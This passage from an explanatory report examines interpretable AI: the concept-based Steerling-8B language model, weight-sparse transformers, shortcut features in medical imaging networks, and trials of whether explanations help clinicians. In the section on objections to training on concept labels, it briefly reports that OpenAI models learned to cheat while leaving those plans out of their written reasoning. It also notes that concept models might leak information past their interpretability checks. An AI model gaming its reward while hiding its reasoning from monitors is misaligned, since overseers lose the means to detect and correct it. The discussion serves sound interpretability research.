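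Madsen and colleagues describe these differences as a small, fixed offset and conclude that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. But the offset is a difference between exponents, not a constant gap in loss. Taken literally, the formulas predict that models with concepts will eventually do better than models without them. Guide Labs doesn't claim this, and thinks the steeper curve comes from the smallest models, where the fixed list of concepts takes up about 89% of the parameters and leaves them unusually weak. This handicap shrinks as the backbone grows. The runs are therefore good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty in the range tested, but they provide little evidence about its size in large models.

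The tested range is also narrower than Guide Labs reports. It describes three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for these runs go from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these runs. A more flexible formula fitted to the small runs predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is somewhat worse than predicted but fairly close for such a large extrapolation.

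Removing the residual clearly reduced capability in a smaller experiment, in which Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text from four options, the version with the residual scored about 36% and the version without it about 31%, where guessing would give 25%. The version without the residual also had a higher loss throughout training. Guide Labs kept the residual, which lets some information bypass the concepts, like a side channel in a concept bottleneck model. Steerling-8B's results therefore apply only to that kind of design, and a strict bottleneck would probably reduce capability more.

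Users can also steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the model's representations. After pretraining, the model did not respond to about a third of the concepts tested, at any strength. Guide Labs then trained it to respond to steering, and a combined score for showing the concept and writing fluently rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Steering has not yet outperformed describing the concept in the prompt, which scored 1.16 before the extra training.

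### Objections to training on concept labels

Some critics object to using interpretability as a training target at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He worries that if developers reward a model for looking good to their inspection method, it will learn to look good even when something is wrong, and they will lose their way of finding out. The OpenAI models that learned to leave their plans to cheat out of their written reasoning are an example.

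The objection has less force against Steerling-8B than against written reasoning, because the concept values enter the calculation of each score. The model can't display one set of concepts and compute its output from another. Leakage is still possible. Madsen and colleagues limit it early in training by often replacing the predicted values with the labels. They phase this out in later stages because a user's text has no labels, and the pressure to leak returns. Their four measures of interpretability might not reveal it. One tracks the overlap between known and discovered concepts, and this overlap nearly doubled when the model learned to follow instructions.

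The model also learns the mistakes of whoever supplies its labels. If the automatic annotator marks every passage about chest pain as "heart disease", the model will learn to confuse the two, and the error won't be visible in explanations that use the label's name. Doctors could check samples of the labels, but 33,732 concepts are far too many for a full review.

### Networks with few connections

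Steerling-8B leaves the backbone as it is, whereas OpenAI researchers removed most of a language model's connections to try to make its internals easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each unit could then take input from only a few others, which discouraged spreading one concept over many units.

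To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model relied on it.

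The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes a nested list if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. Two open brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Among 20 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.1, and the model writes only one. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this failure on long lists, then found it in the complete model and even in dense models of similar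 ability. Predicting errors before they happen is what people want from interpretability in a high-stakes domain. But each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they chose circuits that looked simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the whole model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits simpler and the model more capable, but takes more computation. The researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce an interpretable frontier model, and hope instead to use small sparse models to study dense ones.

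Circuits found on chosen tasks also don't show how much of the whole model people can understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore examined single weights on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied.

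Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.001 higher than it was originally, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the loss 0.009 higher, those places account for 10%. The rule's score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second. Both are 90% here, so the rule scores 90%. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The strict version of the test also requires a reliable average over ten samples of text that the language model had not seen.

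| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The short-story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design, and sparsity raised the share about sixfold in them. The drop between the columns also shows why explanations need thorough testing on new data. On a single new sample of text, 9.0% of the weights in the dense short-story model and 5.0% of those in Pythia-70m still passed, but very few had a reliably high average over ten samples. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled had no reliable short description. Weights with larger effects did better, and about a quarter of them passed. A rule also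 describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### How far this is from the largest models, and how to measure the cost

All these language models are small by current standards. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as many as Steerling-8B's training took. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over 6,000 times as many as Steerling-8B. If sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation at every size, training one only as capable as Steerling-8B would take 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

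The gap between interpretable networks and the largest language models matters less for a hospital that wants to read mammograms. Medical image networks are much smaller, so an interpretable one can be trained at the full size doctors would use. Both medical imaging and language modeling lack a fair comparison between interpretable and ordinary networks.

Measuring any loss of capability in Steerling-8B would require training a second model with the same backbone, text and computation but no concept module. A third model, with concepts but no residual, would show how much capability the strict version loses. Each model would need several training runs because benchmark scores can shift by chance, and a group without a stake in the result should do the testing. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so the comparison would be expensive but well within the means of a large laboratory.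 Repeating it with larger models would show whether the gap grows.

In breast screening, researchers could train an ordinary network and an interpretable one on the same images, tune them with equal effort, and test both on women from hospitals that supplied none of the data. They should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy they would accept, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers. The test would need far more cases than the test set for IAIA-BL, which had 78 images. If 6% of cancers were found only by the ordinary network and 4% only by the interpretable one, the test would have to include about 2,000 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference.

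## Wrong features and how they are found

The test needs women from other hospitals because a network can rely on a shortcut, such as a mark that appears only on one hospital's images, and still score well at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 chest X-rays, and each hospital's images have a different marker in the corner. At the first hospital, 34 patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 1 does. At the start of training, the network gives every image the average probability, 0.175, so its outputs for the first hospital are 0.165 too low on average. If an input is 1 when the first hospital's marker is present and 0 otherwise, the gradient for its weight (error times input) averages 0.5 × (−0.165), or about −0.08, so training raises the weight. A shadow on the lung would gain weight in the same way, because the gradient does not depend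 on why an input predicts the disease.

A model that recognises only the hospital can look quite good. The 35 sick and 165 healthy patients form 5,775 pairs. In 34 × 99 = 3,366 of them, the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. In 2,343 pairs both come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUC is

(3,366 + 2,343/2) / 5,775 ≈ 0.79

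Within either hospital, the same model has an AUC of only 0.5.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found almost exactly this situation in real data (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. That AUC is higher than 0.79 mainly because NIH supplied more of the test images, nearly all of them without pneumonia.

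A network could easily learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal markers in the corners helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

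The table shows the AUC for pneumonia on new patients from the training hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

| Trained on | Same hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 in the last row overstates how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones within one hospital. The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, and the higher figure came largely from telling the hospitals apart. The lower result in external validation therefore corrected an inflated estimate rather than showing that the network got worse at a new hospital.

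To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only the rates. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the internal gain clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

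Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

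### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays without the disease from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The network's performance halved on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

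The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models generalised no better, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to test whether these areas affected the output. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19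 images, also raised the prediction. They used the heat maps to choose what to edit, but the edits show that these features affected the output even if the maps were not faithful.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss shortcuts present in both datasets. Networks can detect a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, even at hospitals they were not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that relies partly on sex will seem to generalise. They conclude that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

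### Hiding the lungs and adding diseases

A cruder edit is to hide the part of the image where the disease should be. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested on images with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. For all five conditions tested, networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

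Some of these results have explanations other than wrong features. An enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid can collect around the lungs. A network trained on whole images may also do badly on cut-out lungs because they look unlike its training images. The pneumonia result is harder to explain in these ways, since pneumonia is an infection of the lung itself and the network was trained on images with the lungs covered.

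The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc. Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance (AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask), and with only the disc they reached 0.78. But the size of the disc also affected the outputs, although it is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0, so a network can use the right part of an image and still rely on the wrong property of it.

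Newer tools can edit an image much more precisely. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a real X-ray while leaving the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, and for the six findings that the researchers kept, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested finding.

Cooke and colleagues then ran existing X-ray models on images before and after the edit. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Even in Ark+, the model that relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have partly learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once. For most findings, the edits also unintentionally added an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images. This makes some of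 the increases legitimate, but it hardly explains why adding fluid in the lungs should change the prediction for a hernia.

Edited images can also help repair a network. Cooke and colleagues trained one on real NIH images together with edited copies, so that it saw separate examples of diseases that usually occur together. On PadChest, which supplied no training data, the AUC for hernia rose from 0.784 to 0.898. The AUC for pneumonia rose only from 0.664 to 0.675, and the result for lung masses became slightly worse. The network also overcorrected. Because each edit had added only one disease, the network tended to underestimate a finding when another was present.

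### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk had learned a different kind of wrong feature. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The researchers assumed that the network had learned this too. They could have corrected that error, but they chose logistic regression because they didn't know what else the network had learned.

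The pattern in the data was real. Besides receiving intensive care, people with asthma tend to seek help sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with this care, 25% would die at home, and the death rate among other patients is 11%. The records contain the 5% and the 11%, but not the 25%. A model trained on them correctly predicts that asthma patients are less likely to die under the usual care. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients will lose the care that kept their death rate low.

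A test on similar data can't reveal this problem, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. A repaired model that rated them as high-risk would score worse, since learning such patterns raises the test score (Caruana, 2022, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*). Caruana considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care. External validation wouldn't reveal the problem either if the other hospitals treated asthma patients the same way.

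Caruana and colleagues trained their 2015 additive model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and found the asthma effect in its graph for asthma. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Both effects may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The speaker in a talk summarized in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suspects that the old neural network had also learned the chest pain effect.

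A doctor can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. Caruana advises developers to keep a suspect input during training and edit the model afterwards. If they left asthma out, the model could shift part of its effect to a related input such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot. But the data can't supply the correct value for the repaired term, because they contain too few asthma patients who went without the extra care.

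The asthma example is the strongest practical case for interpretable models, but it comes from tabular data with 46 named inputs. The same team's model for predicting hospital readmission had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully, and a network that reads X-rays has no term labelled "asthma" to check.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues, but earlier work by Zech and colleagues had already given them reason to suspect the markers. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens without such a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers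 counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched the network's answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the network images that contained it, heat maps highlighted it fairly well. But the maps often highlighted the tag even for a network that ignored it. On images without the tag, which might be all that an unsuspecting user looks at, the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. The blurred background mostly went undetected even when the researchers were looking for it. Concept vectors gave fewer false alarms, but they too revealed the tag only when the researchers tested for it.

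Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. These are the median ratings for networks that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
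| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations did make people more cautious, since the median fell from 4 to 3 even among those who had received no warning. But a 3 is not a rejection, and the only people who clearly rejected the network were those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A hospital would still be taking a risk if it treated an unremarkable heat map as evidence that a network has no shortcuts.

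### Removing bad prototypes and concepts

People can also look for shortcuts among a network's stored prototypes or named concepts. Barnett and colleagues did this with a network for mammograms, then changed how they trained it.

Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could make such a repair in their post-hoc concept bottleneck models. They trained models on photographs in which, for example, beds always appeared with a dog, then tested them on photographs of beds without dogs. Users saw the concepts with the largest weights for each class and deleted those that seemed irrelevant, such as "dog" for the class "bed". The deletions improved accuracy on the test photographs without retraining or additional data.

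Deleting a prototype is less reliable if training continues, because the network can form another one like it. In 2022 Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues therefore asked people which prototypes a network should keep and which it should drop, then penalised the network for learning the dropped ones again. They tested this on bird photographs with coloured squares added as shortcuts. The corrected networks relied less on the squares and did better on images without them.

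Both experiments used shortcuts that anyone could recognise on sight. Image quality is harder to spot, because a prototype taken from a blurred X-ray still looks like a piece of lung. The explanation doesn't show that image quality affected the prediction, as Hoffmann and colleagues found with compressed images. Deleting a concept can also fail if the value of another concept carries the same information.

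### Shortcuts that escape every method

The methods have different blind spots, so it makes sense to combine them.

| Method | Shortcuts it can find | Shortcuts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Those that fail at the new hospitals | Those that all the hospitals share |
| Heat maps | Visible ones in an unexpected place | Those inside the expected area or spread over the image |
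| Inspecting prototypes or concepts | Those that a picture or name reveals | Image quality and leaked information |
| Reading an additive model's graphs | Effects that contradict medical knowledge | Effects that look plausible |
| Editing images | Any that someone thinks of editing | Those nobody suspects |

Shortcuts based on image contrast or sharpness are particularly hard to find, because both affect how the lung tissue that shows the disease looks. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for them in the data instead of in a finished network. They took 46,894 X-rays of patients without disease, split them at random and changed the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only sharpness. If it can then separate positive from negative patients in a COVID-19 dataset, sharpness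 is a possible shortcut there.

On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, this detector reached an AUC of 0.84, and a similar one for contrast reached 0.81. A COVID-19 network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. Another network, trained on data that doctors had collected from the same hospitals over the same period, scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. External validation exposed the shortcut here. The detector could have found it before anyone trained the network, but this method works only for properties that someone has thought to check.

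Many automatic detectors run together can still miss a shortcut. *ShortKit-ML*, a preprint by Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), compared 13 methods that search a network's representations for traces of a named attribute such as sex, age or race. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods that worked on this data to agree removed the false alarms, but it also missed the weakest real shortcut, which only 5 methods detected. Finding a trace of sex in a representation also doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it.

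All of these methods can miss a shortcut if every hospital shares it, it appears in the same part of the image as the disease, and nobody suspects it. Suppose hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, and these scanners produce slightly blurrier images. A network that associates blur with pneumonia would pass external validation. Its heat maps would highlight the lungs, as would its prototypes, and nobody would think to test the network by sharpening the images.

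Zech and colleagues therefore want developers to test networks on new patients in the setting where doctors will use them. They give the example of a network meant to detect collapsed lungs. It may instead learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment, which is easier to see than a small collapse, and still do well on stored images from many hospitals. In an emergency department it would miss newly arrived patients, who don't have a tube yet, and a trial there could reveal this. A trial could also have exposed the asthma error, but only after doctors had acted on the model's predictions and sent asthma patients home.

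## Whether people decide better with interpretable models

If no check catches a shortcut that a network has learned, the doctor who receives the output is the last person who can prevent harm to the patient. An explanation could help doctors judge when to follow the network and when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians cases to diagnose with different kinds of AI advice.

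### Being right, being misled and feeling confident

An explanation can affect doctors' accuracy when the model is right, their accuracy when it is wrong, and how much they say they trust it. Average accuracy over all cases can hide overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong.

Suppose doctors working alone are right in 70% of cases. With a model's advice, they are right in 95% of the cases where the advice is correct and 25% of those where it is wrong. If w is the share of wrong advice, their overall accuracy is

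A = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.25w = 0.95 − 0.7w

If 10% of the advice is wrong, the doctors' accuracy rises from 70% to 88%. But when the advice is wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to 25%, assuming these cases are no harder than the others. If more than about 36% of the advice is wrong, as might happen at a new hospital, the doctors would do better alone. An explanation that only made them more likely to follow the model's advice, right or wrong, could also raise their average accuracy, as long as the model was right more often than they were.

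Wrong advice can have a large effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes research, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which the median sensitivity of people reading mammograms fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. The readers also looked at these images less closely.

Stated trust is easier to measure than the quality of decisions, but it is less informative. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of post hoc explanation for a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate (*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*). All three increased the clinicians' stated trust, and attributions increased it most. But the network had rated all five example patients high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk, so the results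 can't show whether the clinicians would have distrusted a wrong prediction.

### Prototypes for brain recordings and ultrasound

The largest reported gain with an inherently interpretable network is in classifying EEGs. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022; later version in *NEJM AI*, 2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues tested ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network that sorts recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Eight users, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 47% without the network's help and 71% with it. Half the users had help the first time and half the second, so practice is unlikely to explain the gain.

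The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. That hardly matters here, because all eight users improved. If the network had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 256.

It is less clear that the prototypes helped. The screen showed the most similar prototype next to the network's probability for each pattern, and no group saw the probabilities alone. None of the users was an EEG expert, and someone who is right less than half the time can improve a lot by copying a good model. Experts had largely agreed on the 100 recordings. The main results don't separate cases where the network was right from cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether users relied on it too much.

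*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) separated the effect of a model's predictions from that of its explanations. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, without the measurements they normally take. They first worked alone, then saw the estimates of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally saw its prototypes and heat maps as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 when the explanations were added. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and because everyone completed the stages in the same order, practice could also have caused it.

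The effect on individual clinicians varied widely around the average. With the explanations, one clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Four of the ten did worse. One complained that the heat maps and boxes often had nothing to do with the image. Neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit, but those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved.

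Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance as how far a clinician moved from their first estimate towards the network's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A clinician who first says 30 weeks, sees an estimate of 26 and changes to 28 has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the network's estimates and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, again not a significant change. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which was not a significant change either.

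Underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance in this study. When clinicians saw explanations, they ignored a network estimate better than their own more than twice as often as they moved towards a worse one. The network's average error was only 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying its estimate every time.

Even an interpretable network may need a shortened explanation. The Oxford network had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the researchers removed its weaker connections and showed clinicians four prototypes per image, which accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average. Nicolson and colleagues also point out that the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that explanations help, although some clinicians in their study did worse with them.

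### What people do with concept sliders

Concept bottleneck models let people correct the concepts behind a prediction as well as see them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to 12 dermatology clinicians. Each clinician classified the lesions in ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed its diagnosis and 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its value. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

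The model was right on seven of the ten images, and the clinicians were right 78% of the time. They always had the model's help, so the study didn't measure how well they would have done alone. The seven who used the sliders did about as well as the five who didn't (78.6% and 78.0% correct). The clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's first diagnosis 77.5% of the time. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, these figures imply that the clinicians repeated about half of the model's errors, though they might have made some of those errors anyway.

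The sliders helped less than Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections had suggested. The clinicians made 93 changes, and only 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 as adjustments, such as moving a slider to see what would happen. The changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the diagnosis, so the clinicians and the model apparently weighted the concepts differently.

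Furby and colleagues also had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model that recognised the cards and suggested moves. They compared eight groups. Half the groups used a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and the other half used one that did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players chose the best move and how often they agreed with the model.

| Model and display | Best move | Agreement with model |
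|---|---|---|
| Better model, suggestion only | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Better model, with concepts | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| Worse model, suggestion only | 78.1% | 70.4% |
| Worse model, with concepts | 81.4% | 73.9% |

Concepts raised accuracy and agreement. Interventions raised agreement further but did not significantly raise accuracy. Even the results for concepts are weak, because Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of 0.042 for accuracy and 0.036 for agreement. The usual two-tailed tests would double these to 0.084 and 0.072, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

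The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent in places. The text describes a trend towards higher accuracy among players who intervened, but the table shows 83.3% accuracy for them and 84.7% for those who didn't. The text reports 99.8% and 96.4% as the models' accuracy in choosing moves, but these figures are their accuracy in recognising concepts. According to the text, clinicians without heat maps reversed 17.6% of their changes, but the table shows 6 out of 82, or about 7%. These errors don't overturn the finding that interventions brought no clear gain, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between groups.

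### Explanations that did not come from the model's own steps

Larger trials have mostly tested post hoc or simulated explanations. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 US doctors, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each, with simulated AI advice that experts had prepared. The advice was correct for six of the eight. Some doctors saw a box around the suspicious region, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The table shows the doctors' accuracy, with an average calculated for a model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

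| Advice | Highlighted regions | Prototype-style explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average | 75.5% | 70.5% |

On average, the group shown highlighted regions did better, but both groups were wrong about three-quarters of the time when the advice was wrong. Differences between the X-rays can't explain this, because Prinster and colleagues randomly varied which ones came with wrong advice.

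Boxes highlighting part of the image probably helped by showing doctors where to look. When the advice correctly reported a broken rib, 64% of doctors shown a box diagnosed it, compared with 46% of those shown a comparison image. But doctors shown boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate it as significantly more useful.

The difference between 23.6% and 26.1% could easily be chance. If each reading counts as independent, the data are compatible with anything from highlighted regions lowering accuracy under wrong advice by about 11 percentage points to raising it by 6. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation. Radiologists chose the comparison images and no network computed the similarity, so the experiment did not test prototype networks.

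Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested in 2023 whether heat maps protect doctors from a faulty model. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute breathing failure, with advice from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps may have prevented a little of the harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

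### Written reasoning and newer trials

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. The ranges in the table's last column depend on whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

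| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice errors. The figures support this when the alternative is a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is a plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it.

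The gain may come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. That restriction also removed the patients for whom the kind of advice might have mattered most. The figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven patients per group.

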